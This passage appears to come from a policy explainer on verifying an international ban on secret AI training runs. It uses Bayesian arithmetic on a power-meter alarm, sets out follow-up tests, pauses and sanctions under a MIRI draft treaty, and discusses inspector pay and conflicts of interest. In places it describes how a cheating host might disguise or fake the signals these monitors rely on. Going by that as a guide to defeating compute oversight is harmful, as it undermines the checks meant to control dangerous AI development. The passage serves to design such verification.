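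Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips and has declared that they only run chatbots. One night, the meter on its power supply detects the rhythm of a training run. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, honest sites set off this alarm on about 0.15 per cent of days, and the method caught 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise. If the inspectors had previously put the chance of secret training that day at one in 1,000, the chance that the alarm is genuine is

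(0.001 × 0.87) ÷ (0.001 × 0.87 + 0.999 × 0.0015) ≈ 37 per cent.

This is far too high to ignore, but the alarm is still more likely to be false than genuine. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the inspectors had started with an estimate of one in 100, the result would be about 85 per cent.

**Clarification.** The inspectors tell the host to stop deleting records and ask what the chips were doing. The host replies that it was testing a model on a long list of questions, which can produce a similar rhythm.

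**Closer investigation.** The host repeats the test while both sides watch the meter. Suppose an honest host would reproduce the rhythm 95 per cent of the time, and a cheating host could fake it 20 per cent of the time. The chance that the host was training then falls to about 11 per cent if the rhythm returns, and rises to about 90 per cent if it doesn't. The inspectors can also replay a larger sample than usual of that night's records.

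**More intrusive methods.** If the repeat fails, the sealed facility could release more than a yes or no, such as the number of chip-hours the host has not explained. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. People would read the code only as a later step, starting with the host's own employees, who may already have access to it. Letting the inspector read it would give up confidentiality altogether.

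The inspectors could demand a pause, in which the host switches off its chips during the investigation. The MIRI draft allows five days for an explanation and another 24 hours to open the site, but this cluster could complete the 1.6 × 10²⁵-operation run from the earlier example in four and a half days. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for renting a chip, a one-day pause would cost $4.8 million. An honest site could afford this because false alarms would be rare. The bigger problems are that customers would lose their chatbot for a day and that a rival might demand a pause just before a product launch. A fair compromise would be to require the repeat test within a day and a pause only if it fails. The host should save the contents of the chips' memory before any pause, because switching the chips off would erase evidence.

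**The decision.** At 90 per cent, most governments would probably want to act. The MIRI draft's executive council could order more monitoring, make the host give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus for this too, so the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, which the council would review afterwards. A blocked ruling could therefore lead to a unilateral attack, so the two governments should agree beforehand on how much evidence each step requires.

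With the chance of secret training at 11 per cent, the inspectors should close the case but keep a record of it. If the same host had six independent cases like this, the chance that at least one involved secret training would be about 50 per cent. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter a host from hiding a serious violation in a series of ambiguous ones. Such penalties would also punish unlucky honest hosts, so extra inspections would be a fairer first penalty than sanctions.

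Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, because governments rarely accuse a state that has a powerful ally. But many alarms would be false, so the automatic response should be a request for clarification, followed by a visit only if the explanation is inadequate.

### Inspectors who could earn more from the host

Only someone who understands large AI clusters can judge whether the host's explanation makes sense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI companies at about four to 38 times that of an international inspector. They also say the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years. An AI inspector with the same limit would have to find another job in mid-career, and the best offers might come from the companies under inspection.

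A former inspector might take one company's secrets to another. The OPCW's secrecy agreements forbid this for five years after an inspector leaves, which is a long time in AI, where capabilities change every six to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. But such a rule would be hard to enforce, because an engineer can use a remembered idea without copying any files.

Secrecy agreements also don't prevent an inspector from going easy on a future employer. An agreement could require inspectors to report job offers and bar them for two years from working for any company they had inspected. Few good engineers would accept that without compensation. Paying an inspector $500,000 a year for those two years would cost $1 million, more than the $910,000 the inspector would earn in seven years at $130,000 a year. The inspectorate could probably afford this only for a small group of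 specialists.

Borrowing engineers from governments would be cheaper, but UNSCOM did that and ended up with spies on its teams. It would be safer to keep the specialist group small and design the equipment so that other inspectors see only tags, seals and verdicts. Those inspectors would know little that a competitor would pay for, so they would not need the two-year ban.
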